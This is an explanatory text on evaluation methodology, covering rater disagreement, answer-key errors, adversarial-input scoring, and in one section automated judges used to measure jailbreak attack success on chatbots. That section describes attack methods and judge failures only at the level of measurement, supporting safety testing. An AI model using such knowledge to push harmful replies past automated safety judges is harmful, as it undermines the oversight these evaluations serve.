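The radiologists' F1 fell from 0.98 at full agreement to 0.72 at 60% agreement, while the models' F1 stayed near 0.76 at both levels. The models' slightly higher F1 on the disputed X-rays is weak evidence that they read them better, because 58% of those 50 X-rays were positive and a program that always answered "yes" would have had an F1 of 0.73. The radiologists were a little more accurate on these X-rays, though 50 are too few to be sure. On the X-rays with full agreement, the radiologists were clearly more accurate, with 2% wrong compared with 28% for Gemini 3.

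Disputed cases can also mislead people who compare models. Across findings, Gemini 2.5 looked better than Gemini 3 on the X-rays with 60% agreement but worse on those with full agreement.

### How a pooled score hides the gap

A pooled score combines clear and disputed cases. Suppose an expert is right on 95% of clear cases and a model on 75%, and both match the answer key on 60% of disputed cases. If 80% of the cases are clear, the expert scores 88% and the model 72%. If only 20% are clear, they score 67% and 63%, and a reader may conclude that the model is almost as good as the expert.

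For support devices, the pooled scores still show a large gap, because the panel was unanimous on 345 of the 500 X-rays. The gap almost disappears for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), where the pooled F1 was 0.68 for the radiologists and 0.66 for Gemini 3. In the key, 151 X-rays showed an enlarged heart, and at least one panel member had disagreed on 145 of them. F1 doesn't count correct reports of a healthy heart, so the 162 unanimous X-rays, nearly all of them negative, hardly affected the pooled F1.

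On the unanimous X-rays, the radiologists had an F1 of 0.70 and Gemini 3 had 0.35. These figures are imprecise because only six of the 162 X-rays were positive. Gemini 3's scores imply that it found four of the six and raised 13 false alarms. Accuracy, which was 98% for the radiologists and 91% for Gemini 3, is better evidence that the model was weaker on clear cases.

Elangovan and colleagues found a larger gap in a set of about 200,000 mammograms, but that comparison is partly circular. They had no separate doctor to compare with the model, so they simulated one by picking at random from the doctors' labels that had produced the answer key. Where those doctors had agreed, the simulated doctor was bound to be 100% accurate, although a real one would sometimes have disagreed with them.

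### Keeping only the clear cases

Dropping the disputed cases would change the mix of cases in the test. In the cardiomegaly test, 30% of all X-rays were positive, compared with 4% of the unanimous ones, so a model that never reported an enlarged heart would be 96% accurate on the unanimous X-rays. The hospital will also still see patients whose X-rays are hard to read, and it may want help with them most. And a company that sees the scores for each level of agreement before choosing a cut-off can pick the one that suits its model.

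Even a filter that isn't based on difficulty can change the mix of easy and hard cases. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) began with 716 cases that three dermatologists had reviewed. All three considered the photographs usable in 318. The published data had mixed the three dermatologists' diagnoses together, and the researchers could separate them in only 78 cases. Those 78 had more diagnoses per case than the 240 left out, and the dermatologists had been less confident about them, so keeping only those cases probably made the test harder.

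Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting a score for each level of agreement, along with the number of cases, the share of positive cases and the number of experts. This shows how the model does on clear cases without leaving out the disputed ones.

### Four ways to use several opinions

Suppose three of five radiologists see pneumonia in an X-ray and two don't. A model also answers "pneumonia". How much credit it gets depends on the method:

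| Method | Credit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | Three radiologists outvote two |
| One rater at a time | 0.60 | The model agrees with three of the five |
| Distribution over plausible labels | 0.66 | Given these votes, there is a 66% chance that most radiologists would see pneumonia |
| Modelling reliability | 0.14 | The three who see pneumonia are right 70% of the time, and the other two 90% |

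The third figure depends on the assumption that every level of support among radiologists was equally likely before the vote. The fourth depends on the assumptions that half of all such X-rays show pneumonia and that the radiologists err independently. Because the methods give such different credits, a tester should choose one before seeing the model's answers.

In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) recommend scoring a model against each rater's labels separately and averaging the scores when a question has no single correct answer, such as whether a comment is offensive. The average estimates how often the model agrees with a randomly chosen person. If 60% of people find a comment offensive, a model that flags it agrees with 60% of people, but it would get full credit if scored against the majority vote of a large panel.

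Scoring two models against the majority vote instead of individual judgements can reverse their ranking. Suppose 60% of comments each offend 60% of people, and the other 40% each offend 10%. A model that flags every comment agrees with 40% of individual judgements, and a model that flags none agrees with 60%. Against the majority vote of a large panel, the first model scores 60% and the second 40%.

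Whether a patient has a tumour doesn't depend on what radiologists think. Resnick and colleagues advise testers to establish the truth in such cases, for example by biopsy, for at least a sample of patients. Without that information, a panel of radiologists of any size can give a model the wrong score. Suppose the human labels are right 90% of the time. A perfect model will match 90% of them. A model that is right only 80% of the time can also match 90%, if it repeats every human error and gets another 10% of cases wrong.

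Resnick and colleagues think this problem is uncommon, partly because some errors matter more than others. A hospital may face more legal trouble for missing a tumour that 90% of radiologists would have caught than for missing one that 60% would have caught. Scoring against one rater at a time then makes sense, because it penalises the more obvious miss more heavily. But they acknowledge that the patient suffers the same harm either way, so a test meant to measure harm to patients still needs the true diagnosis.

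### Rater equivalence

It's hard to know whether 80% agreement with human raters is good. Resnick and colleagues propose a more intuitive measure, rater equivalence, which is the number of people whose combined judgement would score as well as the model. To calculate it, they do the following:

1. Set aside one rater's labels to serve as the key.
2. Combine the labels of $k$ other raters into a single prediction for each case.
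3. Score this prediction and the model's answers against the rater they set aside.
4. Repeat this with other choices of raters, and average the scores.
5. Increase $k$ until the people score as well as the model, and interpolate between whole numbers.

Their preferred way of combining an item's labels is to predict the next label from patterns in the rest of the data. If an item has two positive labels and one negative, and 90% of other items with those labels received a positive label next, the method predicts a 90% chance that the next label will be positive.

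The method gave a rater equivalence of 4.24 for a model that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, where each comment had 10 to 20 raters. Adjusting the model's probabilities to match how often people saw an attack raised this to 7.63. The model's makers had found that it did better than groups of three people but worse than groups of five, though they used a different sample of comments and scored against the majority vote of ten raters. A model that judged the credibility of news reports had a rater equivalence of only 0.48, so it was about as informative as having one person rate half of the reports.

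Combining the human labels poorly makes the model look better. Resnick and colleagues tested how well votes on Reddit, a discussion site, predict which of two pictures people prefer. The votes predicted as well as 2.39 people when the researchers combined the labels with their preferred method, and as well as 11.41 people when they simply used the share of raters who chose a picture as its probability. The simple method treats a single rater's choice as a certainty, and the scoring rule penalises confident errors heavily. A company could use such a method to claim that its model is as good as a large panel.

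### A range of plausible diagnoses

Dermatologists often name several possible conditions for a photograph, in order of likelihood. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) uses a test that covers 419 skin conditions. Earlier studies gave a condition 1 point each time a dermatologist ranked it first, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on, then treated the condition with the most points as the correct answer.

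Stutz and colleagues replace this single key with a distribution. For each case, they draw 1,000 sets of probabilities for the conditions, all of them plausible given what the dermatologists wrote. The most probable condition in each set serves as the key for that draw. If $C_i$ contains the model's three best guesses for case $i$ and $t_i$ is the most probable condition in a random draw, the score over $n$ cases is

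$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(t_i\in C_i).$$

In one case, six dermatologists mostly suggested haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, or melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Model A's three guesses included haemangioma but not melanoma, and it was right in 70% of the draws. Model B named both and was right in all of them. If haemangioma had been the only accepted answer, both models would have received full credit, and the scores would not have shown that model A had missed a possible cancer.

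At least a quarter of the cases had substantial uncertainty about the most likely condition. The models' accuracy varied by up to four percentage points between the best and worst draws, and scoring against the single key typically overstated accuracy. When Stutz and colleagues required a model's top two or three predictions to match the dermatologists' top two or three, scores fell sharply and the ranking of the four models changed.

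Stutz and colleagues have to choose how much to trust the dermatologists, and more trust produces less apparent uncertainty in the results. The choice of statistical model also matters. In the example, a second statistical model lowered model A's score from 70% to 52%. The researchers therefore report results for a range of settings.

*Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) similarly argues that evaluating against a single label favours models that match it over models that give realistic probabilities. It also notes that experts reach only moderate agreement even when they examine skin tissue under a microscope, the usual gold standard. Biopsies therefore won't settle every case, although they are better evidence than photographs.

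### Modelling how reliable each rater is

Some raters are careless, and others are unusually strict or lenient. STABLEVAL, a method by Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, estimates these differences from the labels alone. It starts with the majority vote and checks how often each rater departs from it, and in which direction. It then uses these estimates to recalculate how likely each answer is to be correct, partly correct or incorrect, and repeats both steps until the results settle. The credit for answer $i$ is

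$$\text{credit}(i)=\sum_c \gamma_{ic}\,v(c),$$

where $\gamma_{ic}$ is the estimated probability that the answer has quality level $c$, and $v(c)$ is the credit for that level, such as 0, 0.5 or 1.

For the X-ray with five radiologists, the credit for answering "pneumonia" would be

$$\frac{0.7^3\times0.1^2}{0.7^3\times0.1^2+0.3^3\times0.9^2}\approx0.14.$$

The numerator is the chance of these five votes if the patient has pneumonia. The second term in the denominator is the chance of the same votes if the patient doesn't. The votes of the two reliable radiologists outweigh those of the other three.

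Bonagiri and colleagues wanted rankings that change less when different people do the rating. They compared STABLEVAL with majority voting, using 65 people's judgements of answers from six chatbots. The raters were unanimous on only 16.6% of the answers. Across random subsets of the raters, the standard deviation of a chatbot's rank averaged 0.26 places with majority voting and 0.20 with STABLEVAL. With all the raters included, both methods gave the same ranking.

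STABLEVAL did not always do better than majority voting. On a small set of medical summaries with only two raters, rankings varied by 0.59 places with STABLEVAL and 0.50 with majority voting. On two other data sets, both methods gave perfectly stable rankings, but each set compared only two systems. In simulations where up to 40% of the raters were adversarial, STABLEVAL's scores were closer to the truth than majority voting's when the share of adversarial raters was higher. With just three labels per answer, they were further away. An older method called Dawid–Skene, which also estimates each rater's reliability but keeps only the most likely label, had the smallest error in every simulation.

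Stable rankings can also be wrong. Ranking chatbots alphabetically, for example, would give the same order with any group of raters. If most raters prefer long answers regardless of quality, STABLEVAL may treat the few who judge quality as unreliable. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that the method can obscure minority views and that it assumes raters make errors independently. For a question such as whether a comment is offensive, scoring against one rater at a time avoids having to decide whose opinion is unreliable.

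### Finding mistakes in MMLU

None of these methods is right for an answer key that contains simple mistakes. To find out how common such mistakes are in MMLU, the multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, took 100 random questions from each subject. Fourteen experts checked the 5,700 questions, using the original sources where they could find them. For each question, they asked:

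1. Are the question and the options clear?
2. Is exactly one of the options correct?
3. Is it the one in the answer key?

More than 9% of the questions failed one of these checks. After adjusting for the uneven number of questions per subject, Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of the whole test is faulty. That figure includes unclear questions and questions with several correct answers, so the share of questions with plainly wrong keys is lower. The error rates from the audits of Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench Verified aren't comparable with this estimate, because neither audit used a random sample of the whole benchmark.

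Virology was the worst subject: 57 of the 100 questions had faults, and about a third had wrong answer keys. One key said that sending the US army to West Africa would prevent outbreaks of Ebola. In formal logic, one question treated two equivalent formulas as different because one had an extra pair of brackets. In chemistry, a program had apparently split multi-line questions in the wrong places, so part of the question became option A and option D was lost.

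Mistakes and disagreements can be hard to tell apart. For a question about the extent to which people in Ethiopia considered their political parties corrupt in 2013, one reputable source supported the answer key and another contradicted it. The law questions assume American law without saying so. The experts also didn't always agree about what counted as a fault. Agreement among three of them was 1.0 for formal logic but only 0.67 for virology, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

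Removing the faulty virology questions raised the scores of ten leading models from 55–60% to 86–93%. Gema and colleagues also report large changes in rank, with Llama 3.1 405B rising from 16th to first in virology. But the 16th place comes from a much longer list of models than the first place. Among the same ten models, it rose from eighth to joint first. Only 43 virology questions were left, and the ten models' scores correspond to between 37 and 40 right answers. The best and worst models were therefore three questions apart, which is too few to establish a new ranking.

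Some other score changes can't be due to the answer key. On the human sexuality questions, GPT-4's score fell from 91% to 43% when the researchers kept only the sound questions. If GPT-4's answers had stayed the same, such a drop would have required removing at least 84% of the questions. Something else must have changed, perhaps how the scoring program read GPT-4's answers.

In law and formal logic, some models matched the answer key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest these models may have memorised the recorded answers. The result is only weak evidence of memorisation, because an unclear question can still have an answer that is easy to guess.

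### When the model is right and the key is wrong

The better a model is, the more likely it is that when its answer differs from the key, the key is wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, a typical one of which would take a leading expert about a day or less. The model, which could search the web and write programs, solved 49 of the 50. The researchers initially thought it had got several more wrong, but when they consulted the physicists who had written those problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions and concluded that GPT-6 Astra had answered all of these problems correctly.

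Two other problems didn't fully specify which conventions to use, so Chandra and colleagues changed the key to accept the ones the models had chosen. It would be unfair to mark a correct calculation wrong for using a different convention. But readers need to know that the researchers made this change after seeing the answers, and the researchers do name both problems.

Rechecking only the mismatches is less risky here than in most tests. The answers are numbers that are very hard to guess, so a wrong answer will probably match a wrong key only if the model and the physicist made the same mistake. In a multiple-choice test with four options, a wrong answer can easily match a wrong key by chance.

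### The one-sided audit

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and the key marks 900 of its answers right. The company asks experts to review the 100 answers marked wrong, and they find that 30 were right. The company corrects the key and reports a score of 93%. Nobody has reviewed the other 900 answers, 10 of which were wrong but matched a faulty key. The true score is

$$\frac{900+30-10}{1000}=92\%.$$

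The audit still brought the score closer to the truth, from two points too low to one point too high. But if 30 of the 900 had matched a faulty key, the original 90% would have been correct, and the audit would have added three points of error.

The corrected key also favours the model that the company audited. Suppose a rival model is equally good. Of the test's 1,000 questions, 40 have a wrong answer in the key. Each model answers 30 of those correctly and gives the key's wrong answer on the other 10, but the two models match it on different questions. Both score 90% under the original key. The company then corrects the key only on the 30 questions that its own model got right. Its model gains 30 marks and scores 93%. The rival gains 20 marks on those questions but loses the 10 it had got by matching the wrong answers, so it scores 91%. If the company had corrected all 40 answers, both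 models would have scored 92%.

Gema and colleagues avoided this problem by picking questions at random, whether or not any model had answered them correctly. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified was closer to one-sided because it concentrated on problems that models often failed. It was therefore well suited to finding tests that reject working programs, but tests that accept broken programs are more likely to be among the problems that models passed.

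The company could check both sides with less work by reviewing all 100 answers marked wrong and only a random 300 of the 900 marked right. The experts would find three or four faulty matches in the sample on average, and multiplying the number they find by three estimates the total for all 900. The corrected score would average 92%, with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points.

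## Scoring adversarial inputs when the correct answer is unclear

Testers usually score a model's answer to an attacked input against the answer recorded for the original. If the original photo shows a horse, they count any answer other than "horse" for the altered photo as an error. This is fair only if the altered photo still shows a horse. *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an attack on a film-review classifier changed "I love the way" to "I hate the way". The classifier correctly switched from "positive" to "negative", but the attack counted as a success.

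Conversely, if an attack changes the correct answer and the model still gives the old one, the tester counts the model as robust even though its answer is wrong.

### Digits that turn into other digits

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for altered images of handwritten digits on which a model should have changed its answer. Given an 8, for example, their program found the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and altered the 8 to look more like it. Forty people then classified a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

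When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the program caused a switch with 37% of 100 images. One of the researchers edited 50 images by hand within the same limit and caused a switch with 88% of them. None of the unaltered images caused a switch.

They then tested a model with a proven robust accuracy of at least 87% at this limit. On the program's 100 images, its answers matched 96% of the original labels but only 63% of people's new labels. On the hand-edited images, its answers matched 12% of people's labels. The proof is correct, but it shows only that the model keeps giving the original answer, which was no longer right for many of these images.

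Training a model to ignore changes can make it more likely to miss those that alter the correct answer. When changes were limited to 0.3, people saw a new digit in 21 of the program's images. An ordinary model agreed with them on a third of these images, while a model trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 agreed on none. The sample is small, but the other robust models also did worse than the ordinary one.

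### Photos that people can't recognise

The usual limit for colour photos is much stricter, at 8 out of 255, or about 0.03 on the same scale. Even so, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues found in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) that attacks within this limit can change what people see. Their model led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 standings in April 2026 and classifies 7,371 of 10,000 photos correctly under attack. Three team members and GPT-4 classified the other 2,629 attacked photos and rated their confidence as high or low.

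The researchers called a photo valid if at least two of the four people classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. 727 photos were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the model, often because the attack had added something that looked like another animal or vehicle. The rest showed nothing clear. Leaving out the invalid photos raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49% (7,371 of 9,273).

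That correction is one-sided, because nobody checked the 7,371 photos that the model got right. Some of them may also have come to look like something else, as Tramèr's digits did, in which case the model's score should be lower.

An invalid photo also doesn't show that the model would have resisted a fair attack, since a smaller change to the same photo might have fooled the model but not people. The model's score would be 80.98% if it could resist every fair attack on the 727 photos, and would remain 73.71% if it could resist none. Some photos may have been hard to recognise even before the attack, since the model got about 630 of the 2,629 wrong without one.

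Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an average person would classify 90.46% of all the attacked photos correctly, close to the accuracy at which they expect larger models and more data to stop helping. But people correctly classified only about 64% of the photos they saw, and the estimate assumes they would get all 7,371 of the others right. The figure also doesn't show how people would do against attacks designed to fool them, because these attacks were designed to fool the model.

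### Sentences that change their meaning

A limit on pixel changes has no good equivalent for text, where one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, applied 14 attack methods to five language tests and filtered the results. They report that around 90% of the altered examples changed the original meaning or misled people. Their own figures don't support this. Here is what happened, on average, to every 100 sentences from film reviews that five of the methods had altered and that had fooled one model:

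| Outcome | Sentences |
|---|---|
| Removed because they didn't fool two other models | 62 |
| Removed because more than 15% of the words had changed | 16 |
| Removed because fewer than four of five people agreed on an answer | 8 |
| Removed because people agreed on a different answer | 4 |
| Kept | 10 |

People never saw the first 78 sentences. A sentence that fails to fool a second model may still have kept its meaning. Across the five tests, people rejected 10% to 14% of all the altered sentences, or 53% to 71% of those they saw.

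Even these higher shares are hard to interpret. The first filter probably raised the share of bad sentences, because sentences that fool three models are more likely than others to have a new correct answer. The second filter probably lowered it. The majority answer from the same group of workers was wrong for 5% to 15% of unaltered sentences, so some rejections had nothing to do with the attacks.

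Chen and colleagues had people check altered sentences more directly. Three popular kinds of attack produced valid sentences only 20% to 31.5% of the time. A valid sentence had to be understandable and keep both the original answer and the meaning of the words that determined it, so some invalid sentences may still have had the same correct answer.

Their framework for testing language models gives heavily altered text less weight instead of removing it. It covers eight kinds of change, including typing errors, synonyms and irrelevant additions. The tester generates at least 100 versions of each sentence at each degree of change, and records both the share the model gets right and whether it gets all of them right. If $\theta_1$ is the score on the most heavily altered text and $\theta_n$ the score on the least altered, the final score is $V_n$, where

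$$V_1=\theta_1,\qquad V_t=\beta V_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\theta_t.$$

With $\beta=0.5$ and five degrees of change, the most lightly altered text gets half the weight, the next a quarter, then an eighth, and the two most heavily altered a sixteenth each. Chen and colleagues advise a smaller $\beta$ in high-stakes uses to emphasise heavily altered text, but in this formula a smaller $\beta$ gives that text less weight.

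The weights suit some kinds of change better than others. When typing errors affected 5% of the characters, 96% of the sentences were valid, but only 2% were valid when errors affected 80%. Changing word endings, such as "watch" to "watched", left at least 98% valid at every degree of change. Replacing 5% of the words with supposed synonyms left only 44% valid, so most of the synonym-replaced text that gets the greatest weight is invalid. Chen and colleagues suggest that later versions could use people's validity ratings as the weights.

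A more reliable method is to have people label a random sample of the altered inputs without seeing the original labels or the model's predictions. The sample should include inputs the model got right as well as those it got wrong. Mixing in unaltered inputs, as Tramèr and colleagues did, shows how often people mislabel inputs even without an attack.

### When another model does the scoring

A chatbot's reply to a harmful request has no answer key, so each reply has to be judged harmful or not. An attack can produce thousands of replies, so researchers usually use an automated judge. The attack success rate then depends on the judge as well as the chatbot.

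*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audits such judges. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a common safety test, and sent them to four open-weight models, unchanged or using one of four attack methods. A first judge, StrongREJECT, flagged the replies it considered harmful. People then rated 6,642 flagged replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. Instructions that wouldn't work still counted as harmful if the model had tried to comply.

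People rated 1,437 of these flagged replies as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, so almost four out of five flags in this sample were false alarms. The published percentages are 78% harmful and 22% harmless, but the counts give the reverse, so the researchers seem to have swapped them.

The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the replies. Half the replies for each combination of model and attack were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57%, or 53% according to one caption. Accuracy varied by condition. On replies to unchanged requests, HarmBench's own judge was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for Gemma-27B.

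A different cut-off wouldn't have helped much. For replies from Llama-3.1-8B, a judge called JailJudge scored a random harmful reply above a random harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Combining the judges didn't solve the problem either, because sometimes almost all of them gave the same wrong answer.

The judges did no better than a coin flip on this sample, but that result can't be generalised to all replies. Most replies to attacks are refusals or irrelevant text, which are easy to recognise, and the first judge had already removed most of them. It had wrongly flagged every harmless reply left in the sample, so similar judges were likely to make the same mistakes. The sample is still the right one for studying false alarms, since each wrongly flagged reply could have been counted as a successful attack.

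But the audit can't show how many harmful replies the first judge missed, because people didn't label any of the replies it had cleared. Other work suggests that such misses can be common. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) found that small changes in style that left replies just as harmful could increase the share of harmful replies a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. A low attack success rate may therefore mean that the judge missed harmful replies.

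### How many tries can create a false success

Suppose a model refuses every harmful request, and a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. With one try per request, the attack success rate would be about 1%. If the attacker gets 100 tries and needs only one flagged reply, the chance of an apparent success is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%.$$

One method in the audit made up to 10,000 tries per request. With 10,000 tries, even a judge that wrongly flags only one harmless reply in 10,000 would produce a false success on about 63% of requests. On 200 requests, the tester would report about 126 successes when there were none.

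The calculation assumes that the judge's errors are independent. If the judge wrongly flagged every reply to 1% of the requests and none of the others, 100 tries would still produce a success rate of only 1%. Replies to the same request tend to be similar, so the real figure is probably between 1% and 63%. The tester can find it by reading the flagged replies.

An attack that uses a judge's scores to guide its search has a similar problem, because it may find replies that the judge wrongly scores as harmful. In the audit, people did not consistently rate replies from later in an attack's search as more harmful than earlier ones.

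The researchers corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision on that attack, which is the share of flagged replies that people also rated harmful. For example, if an attack had a reported success rate of 80% and the judge's precision was 25%, the corrected rate would be 20%. The rates fell considerably for several attacks. In one comparison, the method that relied on many tries went from the highest success rate to the lowest.

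Multiplying by precision makes sense if the tester stops at the first flagged reply. If a request has five flagged replies and each has an independent 22% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is about 71%. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged replies per request, though someone still has to read them to know whether any are harmful.

### Checking both flagged and unflagged replies

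The precision correction can only lower the success rate, since it removes false alarms but doesn't add missed harms. Suppose a judge flags 500 of 10,000 replies, or 5%. People read a random 200 of the flagged replies and find 50 harmful, which suggests about 125 in all 500 and a corrected rate of 1.25%. They also read a random 400 of the 9,500 unflagged replies and find four harmful, which suggests another 95. Including these raises the estimate to 220 harmful replies, or 2.2%. This better estimate is still rough, because the 95 is extrapolated from only four replies.

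The readers shouldn't know which replies the judge flagged. Unless they label some unflagged replies too, nobody can estimate how many harmful replies the judge missed. The auditors thought labelling unflagged replies would be too inefficient because nearly all of them are harmless, which is a good reason to label only a small sample.

The same labels can be used to correct later results. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula for the true share of positive cases, which here are harmful replies. It is equivalent to

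$$\text{true share}=\frac{p-a}{h-a}.$$

Here $p$ is the share of all replies that the judge flags, $h$ is the share of harmful replies it flags, and $a$ is the share of harmless replies it flags by mistake. In the example, $h$ is about 57% and $a$ is about 4%. If the judge flags 12% of replies in the next test, the corrected share of harmful replies is about 15%, so this time the judge's figure is too low.

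If the judge does no better than chance, it flags harmful and harmless replies equally often, so the denominator is zero and the formula gives no estimate. If the denominator is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in $p$ becomes an error of ten points in the result. The formula estimates the share of replies that are harmful, not the share of requests on which at least one of many tries succeeded.

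The audit's results for Llama and Gemma suggest that a judge's error rates for one model may not apply to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises researchers not to use the same correction for several models by default. It recommends reporting the judge's error rates with confidence intervals, and warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest error left after correction can make the worse one score higher.

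The auditors also propose testing models only on requests that are easier to judge. They picked the 41 requests on which the judges had been most accurate, which raised average accuracy from 57% to 70%. Some of this gain probably comes from regression to the mean, because they used the same judgements to choose the requests and to measure the improvement. Even if the whole gain is real, the judges would still be wrong 30% of the time on a balanced set of flagged replies. The test would also no longer cover the harms that are hardest to recognise.

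Even with a perfect judge, a success rate after one try isn't comparable with one after 10,000. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on comparisons between unlike things or on poor measurements. Anyone comparing two models should give the attacker the same requests and number of tries on both, and have people check a sample of the judge's decisions for each.

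## What gets reported, and what a full report contains

Readers see only the scores that somebody chose to publish. Several researchers have audited published results to find what is missing, but they can rarely recover the unpublished scores.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

On Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard for language models, people type a request, get answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard gives each model $i$ a strength $\pi_i$ that fits the votes as well as possible under the formula

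$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}.$$

The published score is a rescaled version of this strength. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of about two million votes and examined 243 models. They also collected 5,800 votes from the site between January and March 2025, which let them identify unreleased models that companies were testing under other names. Meta had 27 of these before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten. The companies didn't have to publish the scores of versions they dropped, so they could test many and show only the best.

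The researchers submitted the same model twice under different names to see how much its score would vary by chance. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that this gap was ordinary statistical noise. Arena was right, because each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which means two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. But a company that may keep the higher of two such scores gains about 6 points on average. If it may keep the highest of 27, it gains about 21 points on average, assuming the errors are independent.

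The two sides also disagree about how large the effect is in practice. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing. In a summary, they put the gain at about 100 points from testing ten versions, but in the main text they put it at about 50 points from 20 versions. Arena objects that these figures depend on how much variation the researchers built into the simulation, and puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Only the part of the simulated gain due to luck is a winner's curse. Some of the gain would be real, because a company that tries 20 different versions will probably find one that voters like better.

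Arena says that this bias fades as people cast new votes. Suppose a model's first 2,000 votes overstate its score by 10 points because the company picked it for those votes. After 2,000 more votes, the combined score is about 5 points too high, and after 18,000 more it is about 1 point too high. If more than ten models were in private testing at once, Arena plans to label a score "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes. In this example, half of the bias would remain when the label came off. Leaving the first 2,000 votes out of the published score would remove the bias immediately.

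Outsiders can't work out how much Meta gained, because the scores of its other versions are private. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to, say, three private versions at a time. The limit would reduce the bias, but readers could correct for it only if every score were published. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues also say that only a few companies knew they could test many versions privately. Arena replies that any developer may do so and that its policy has been public since March 2024.

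Models can also drop out of the comparison. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped receiving votes, though Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. The requests also changed; for example, the share in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that stops receiving votes keeps a score based on older requests, so that score may no longer be comparable with a new model's. Arena has said it will mark retired models clearly.

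### What other reports leave out

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent audit, covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the records lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. The most common omissions were the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Where both developers and outsiders had reported a score for the same model and benchmark, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records contained an average of 16.6% of them.

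For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers usually can't compare two independent results. When several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the threshold doesn't account for the number of questions in the test.

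Reuel and colleagues gathered the records mostly from existing collections, so their database could lack a setting that the original paper gives. No benchmark in the database had a link to a registered plan, but those links could be missing for the same reason, so some people may still plan tests in advance.

Smaller audits have had similar results. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their tests. Papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for older kinds of benchmark, and none of the agent papers reported what the tests had cost. This was a pilot study, and the researchers aren't sure that they scored the right things.

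*Typed Decision Models* (2026) reviewed 27 papers that test one new kind of model. Twelve gave no confidence intervals or significance tests for their main results, and at least seven had changed the design, the measure or a cut-off after an evaluation. In one of these, a series of changes to the input raised the correlation with the correct scores from 0.576 to 0.797. The changes may have been real improvements, but readers can't tell how much of the gain would carry over to new data.

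Missing records can make a result impossible to repair. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) compared one benchmark's description with what the researchers had run. The prompts, images and patient selection all differed from the description. Recalculating the statistics corrected three numbers but couldn't fix the rest, and nobody had kept all the models' raw replies. The paper withdraws every claim about the models' performance, safety and ranking.

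### Registering the plan in advance

Preregistration means publicly committing to the hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. It prevents researchers from choosing an analysis because they like its result.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much freedom researchers have to choose what they report. Its simulation tested whether language models are prone to anchoring, in which an estimate moves towards a number just mentioned. Vaccaro varied the model, the instructions, the questions, the distance of the mentioned number, the way that number was presented and the treatment of extreme answers, which gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. Some versions showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could pick three versions with different models that all showed anchoring and present them as evidence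 that the effect is robust.

Under Vaccaro's template, researchers register the exact model version, the full text of the prompts, the main outcome, the statistical test and how they will handle refusals and unreadable answers. They also report how many prompts and models they tried during development. A researcher who tried 15 prompts before registering one may have picked it because it gave the expected result, though trying that many is not necessarily wrong.

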